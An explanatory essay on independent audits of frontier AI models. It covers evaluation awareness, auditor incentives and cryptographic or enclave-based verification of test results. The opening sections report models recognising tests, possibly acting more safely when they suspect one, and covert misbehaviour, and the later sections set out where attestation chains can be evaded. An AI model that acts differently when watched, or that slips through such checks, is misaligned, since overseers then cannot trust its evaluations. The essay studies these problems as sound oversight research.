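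Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a system card in which Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. It also describes training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced models' covert misbehaviour but made them more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the test.

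It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) gave hazardous tasks to models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and the model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, the overall rate would be 36% instead of the 39% expected without suspicion, a small error. If it always suspected a test, the error would be 15 percentage points.

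But suspicion may not be the cause, because an obviously dangerous task might both look like a test and be easier to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model concluded that it was probably in a test and considered that refusing might be the correct answer, but still poured the hazardous liquid. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, in which case any count of such remarks would be too low.

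*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness the researchers measured. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit protocol that ends with a restricted claim instead of a score. An auditor might write that a model behaved safely in tests it showed no sign of recognising as tests. A claim like this seems a sensible minimum for any audit report.

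Researchers disagree about how serious the problem already is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI, quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is pretty strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks for any long-term goal. Both could be right, since Selsam was describing a trend and Mallen was describing current systems.

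### Auditors assigned by lottery in Gujarat

Access is of little use if an auditor has a reason not to report what she finds. The Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, an audit often cost less than the pollution measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors presumably made up the readings.

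Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's regulator. They included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the audits in four ways over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
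3. A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well the readings matched.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new one cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

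This is unusually strong evidence that incentives affect both the auditor and the audited company. It also casts doubt on the safeguards common in AI audits, because Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with a client, as the Digital Services Act does, and could punish dishonest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed, and they caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than AI safety. A second agency can take another sample from the same chimney, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company monitors its agents adequately.

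Some parts of an AI audit would be easy to repeat, however. A second team could reread a fifth of the approval records the first team examined, or rerun a fifth of its tests. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. They suggest it could inspect audits by having a separate auditor repeat them with the same access.

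### Licensed verifiers and credit rating agencies

Other proposals keep competition between auditors and try to control it with licences. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a system in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. The regulators would compete for the business of AI companies, each of which would have to hire one. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic develop the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The nonprofit Fathom, led by Andrew Freedman, proposes a voluntary version in which developers certified by "independent verification organizations" would get some protection from lawsuits. California's new law uses the same term but does not include that protection.

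Private regulators could develop better tests much faster than a government could, but Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that they would instead compete to be fast, cheap and undemanding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency refused to give the highest rating, a bank could go to another. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings were small and years away, while a strict agency would have lost customers immediately.

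Research on ratings supports part of this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

The 2020 proposal partly anticipates Scholl's objection. The government would set public goals and oversee the results, so private regulators would compete only on how cheaply and conveniently they met those goals, and one that fell short could lose its licence. This might work for harms that are frequent enough to count, such as errors in medical advice, but it would work much worse for rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator could have a perfect record until one happened. Hadfield and Clark concede that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

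Scholl also points out that assigning auditors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones, but would remove the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial solution, since auditors who could not compete for clients still earned more for being accurate. For AI, an oversight body could reward an auditor who found a problem that a second team confirmed, though it would be harder to reward one who correctly found nothing.

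### Money and qualified people

Someone other than the audited company could also pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possibilities, and favour more research before choosing one. Insurers have a particular interest in accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

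Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a levy under which the leading companies would each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They put this at $10–50 million at 2025 spending levels. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors, who would rotate between companies. Even $10 million could pay for up to ten level 2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate, so the amount looks manageable.

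Qualified people are harder to find. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on outside assessments of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21–50 employees, Apollo Research 15–20, and the UK government's AI Security Institute more than 100 technical staff. Companies also give these people little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

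The field is also small enough that almost everyone in it has some tie to the companies. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with people who work at AI companies. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, although Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR reports that the companies' press releases didn't address this possible conflict of interest.

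People who want to reform auditing can also have ties to AI developers. *The Launch of AVERI* introduces Brundage's own institute for improving audits of frontier AI. Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and the institute's funders include Fathom and several current and former employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of its money, and Brundage published the list of funders, which lets readers judge the ties.

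Excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody competent to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company, but would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical jobs under that auditor's supervision. They would also train academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills. New auditors may still avoid the riskiest models, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn from the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as someone remains liable for the harm.

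## Checking by hardware and cryptographic proof

Qualified auditors are scarce and many have ties to the companies they assess, so it would help if outsiders could check some facts about a model without relying on anyone's word. For example, a developer might want to prove that its secret model got a certain score on a safety test. It can run the test on a processor that signs a record of what it ran, or publish a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly. Neither method reveals the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up.

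### How a signed test works

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. It relies on hashes and enclaves.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, such as one containing a model's weights. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a hash to commit itself to one model without revealing anything useful about the weights.

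An enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory to stop even the machine's owner from reading it. It also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a statement of which software the enclave is running, called a hardware attestation. Its reliability depends mainly on the chip, whereas the reliability of the company attestations in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo depends on OpenAI's honesty.

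The test then takes five steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. An enclave starts, and the processor signs a hash of the enclave's software. The developer and the auditor each check that this is the software they approved.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test so that only this enclave can decrypt them. Neither side sees the other's files.
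4. The enclave calculates a hash of the model and a hash of the test, runs the test and produces a single score.
5. The processor signs a record that links both hashes to the score. The enclave publishes the record in a public log and shuts down.

The record might amount to "software 3f9a ran test 7c21 on model b804, and 2.4% of the replies were toxic", though real hashes are much longer. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. They can also rebuild the software from its public source code and see whether its hash is 3f9a.

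Schnabl and colleagues say that the signed record includes the score, but in their pseudocode the processor signs only the two hashes. This is probably a slip, but if a programmer copied the pseudocode exactly, someone could attach a better score to a genuine signature, because the signature wouldn't cover the score.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They compressed the model by rounding each weight to 4 bits because the enclave had little memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). The table compares the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs language models.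 Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries, XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies, ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times the GPU's, but that figure matches the cost of the ordinary processor. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

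Most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with built-in protection could cost as little as five times the normal amount. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives a more optimistic figure of up to 98% of normal speed on the company's newer GPUs, up to eight of which can work together under protection. That speed is a best case, reported by the company that sells the chips.

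If a model is too large for the test enclave, another enclave can compress it and sign a record linking the hashes of the two versions. The record would prove where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. The compressed Llama answered noticeably fewer MMLU questions correctly than the full one, although the two tests also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

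### The first test of a proprietary model

Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 that outsiders had tested one of its models in this way. The aim, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), was to keep the test questions out of a model's training. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

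The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, far from Google's most capable. AVERI, Brundage's institute, tested it with questions from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed, on topics such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The enclave was meant to hide the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for both trials.

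In the full design, each side inspects the other's code before it runs. A developer can redact secret parts of its code, but the enclave then restricts those parts to basic operations that can't send data out. Google found it too difficult to rewrite Gemini's code this way for the pilot, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google's own services, on its cloud, also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup.

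Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose these weaknesses. The pilot is stronger evidence that two organisations can agree to work this way than that Google could not have seen the questions. Reaching agreement seems to have been the harder part, because legal work and code review delayed the project more than computing did.

### Proof without a special chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret facts behind it. For a language model, the statement might be that a certain model produces a certain answer from a certain input. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. The developer then turns the model's arithmetic into a huge set of equations and answers random mathematical challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false.

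*NanoZK* (2026) keeps the model's weights and the input hidden, and makes the commitment, the answer and the proof public. Whoever checks the proof compares the commitment with the one the developer announced for that model. The developer proves each layer separately and links the layers with hashes, so many computers can share the work.

Unlike an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip's manufacturer. But the developer needs the test questions to run the model and construct the proof, so this method can't keep a test secret from the developer.

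The proofs are small and quick to check, but slow to produce. With a system called zkLLM, a proof for a 7-billion-weight model was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check but more than six minutes to produce, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *DiFR* (2025) gives a time for a larger model, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports much faster proofs.

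| Calculation | Weights | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use on a GPU, without proof (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion | About 2.5 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Proof with zkLLM (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference |
| Proof with zkLLM (*DiFR*) | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass through the model |
| Proof with zkLLMPoT (*zkLLMPoT*) | 1–2 billion | 41–59 seconds for 512 tokens |
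| Proof with zkLLMPoT (*zkLLMPoT*) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

These measurements come from different machines and may not cover exactly the same operations, so they show only roughly how much the methods have improved. None involves a model with more than 13 billion weights. According to Trask and colleagues, the largest frontier models are growing beyond trillions.

*DiFR* cites an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-weight model. Generating an answer of that length without a proof would take the GPU in the table about 10 seconds. The estimate may be too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token. A language model can process all the tokens of a finished text in one pass, so a developer could probably wait for the whole answer and prove it at once. Users still wouldn't wait minutes for each reply,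 but an auditor could ask for proofs of 20 randomly chosen answers from the previous day.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. The developer commits to the model's internal values, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals a small sample of them. The drawback is that the check relies on the assumption that different models' internal values differ enough to tell the models apart, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on cryptography.

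### Proofs about training

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it takes far longer, changes the weights at every step and often involves randomness, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. The survey describes ZkAudit, a method in which a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. An auditor can later ask for calculations on the committed data, such as how many documents came from a particular website.

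Such a proof could confirm a developer's claim that it trained a model on three trillion words, but not that the developer had the right to use them. It is also far from practical for a frontier model, because three trillion tokens would make almost six billion passages of 512 tokens, the length that *zkLLMPoT* measured.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that checks a random sample of a fine-tuning run instead of proving the whole run. In fine-tuning, a provider trains an existing model further on a customer's data. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each of which covers a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The provider saves the model's state at the edges of each block and sends the customer hashes of these states. Later the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave recalculates them and compares the results. The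 enclave never has to hold the whole model, so AFTUNE works for models too large to fit inside one.

Recording the hashes lengthened training by 11–28% for a model with 14 billion weights and by 18–36% for one with 8 billion. Storage may be a bigger obstacle, because the larger model needed 179–304 gigabytes of saved states for only 2,048 training examples.

Suppose a run has 1,000 blocks, the provider cheated in 100 of them, and the customer checks 10 at random. The chance of catching the provider is about 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If the provider cheated in only one block, the chance falls to 1%. Customers can improve their odds by choosing blocks according to the kind of cheating they fear. To look for tampered training data, for instance, they can check the first layers at every step. They should keep their choice secret until the provider has sent all the hashes.

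The recalculated numbers never match exactly because different chips round differently, so the check has to allow for small errors. When Jin and colleagues checked models' answers in a common low-precision format, they had to allow errors so large that an attacker could exploit them, but using higher precision mostly solved this problem.

AFTUNE also takes the original model as given. Developers could perhaps use it to show an auditor that they carried out the safety training they describe, but not how they trained the model before that.

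### Whether the served model is the tested one

Suppose the company behind the invented chat assistant for lonely users tells them they are talking to the same model that passed the company's deception test. The test required the assistant never to claim to love, miss or need a user in 500 scripted conversations. Proving the company's claim requires securing every step between the tested weights and the reply on a user's screen.

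| Link | How to secure it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company used the agreed test | Hash of the test program and conversations, fixed in advance | The agreed test may be too easy |
| The score belongs to these weights | Hardware attestation, published in a log | The company may have tested many versions and published only the one that passed |
| The served weights come from the tested ones | The same hash, or an attested conversion | Compression may have changed the model's behaviour |
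| The serving machine loaded those weights | An enclave that compares the hashes and stops if they differ | Some users may be connected to machines without enclaves |
| The instructions, tools and filters match those in the test | Hashes of all of them, at the test and in use | The company may have hashed only the weights |
| This reply came from this setup | A signed reply or a zero-knowledge proof | The user may never check it |

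Schnabl and colleagues designed their procedure to cover most of this chain. The enclave that serves the model downloads the test record and will not run a model with the wrong hash. With each reply, the user gets a signed record of the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score. If the answer suggests that the audit missed something, the user can take this record to a regulator. *Cove* offers a general way to join such steps, so developers and auditors don't have to design a new procedure for each audit. Its demonstration covers the confidential test.

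The log protects well against later changes to a result, but much less well against selective publication. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and then published the best. To prevent this, the log would have to record every test that starts, including those with no published score.

A company can easily make the deployed system differ from the tested one by changing the system prompt. It might test the model with a system prompt telling it to be honest about being software, then serve it with one telling it to act as a devoted partner. The weights would be identical, so a record that covered only the weights would still be valid. If the hashes also covered the system prompt, the mismatch would be visible, and the company could still keep the text secret. But it would have to rerun the test whenever it changed a sentence of the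 prompt. This seems reasonable if the test is automated, and it would help keep audit findings current.

Added tools are harder to deal with. Suppose the company gives the assistant a memory of earlier conversations. An enclave can attest which memory software is running, but the contents differ for every user. All 500 test conversations began with an empty memory, so they provide little evidence of how the assistant behaves towards someone who has confided in it every night for three months. The company would have to add tests with realistic memories, but could never cover them all.

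An undisclosed internal model isn't part of the chain, so it doesn't break any link. The company's engineers could be using a far more capable model that has never run in an enclave, while every record for the public assistant is genuine. Finding that model would take an audit at the highest assurance levels, which Brundage and colleagues considered not yet feasible.

The user also has to trust whatever checks the signatures. Almost nobody will check them by hand, and if the company's own app shows a green tick, the user is relying on the company again. Trask and colleagues hope for something like the padlock in a web browser, where software from another organisation does the checking.

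### Trust in the chip

An enclave replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's signing keys leaked, someone could forge attestations for tests that never took place. Parts of the chip's lowest-level software are also secret, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would normally have to collude to deceive a user. This is reassuring when they are separate companies with little reason to cheat, but Amazon filled both roles in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype.

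Researchers have also found flaws in several manufacturers' enclaves. Some let an attacker infer protected data from side effects of the computation, and others let an attacker interfere with protected memory. Manufacturers can fix many flaws with updates, and an auditor can refuse attestations from chips that lack those updates, but this protects only against reported flaws. Security also depends on who has physical access to the machines, and in a frontier developer's own data centre that would be the developer. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind enclaves are acceptable for this purpose.

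Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that people can rely on whichever they trust. This would make the result harder to fake, but the model and the questions would be more likely to leak, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reproducibly check it, or if it is stronger than the evidence supports. Hardware attestation can help with the first problem but not the second, because a model that recognises a test can also do so inside an enclave, and the signature would still be valid if the deception test were a bad one.

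A signed result also does not show what managers did with it. If the log contains a failing score and the company released the model the next day, outsiders can see that something went wrong. But the log contains nothing about risks the company never tested for, even if the model passed the tests it was given. An auditor would still need to know which tests the company had promised and who approved the release.

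The post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests running an open language model inside an enclave to repeatedly check a developer's internal practices for an outside auditor. The model might read every approval record and report only how many were late, so the auditor wouldn't need to see the records. But it could read only the records the company supplied, so if someone had backdated a late approval, the check would pass and the chip would sign the incorrect result.
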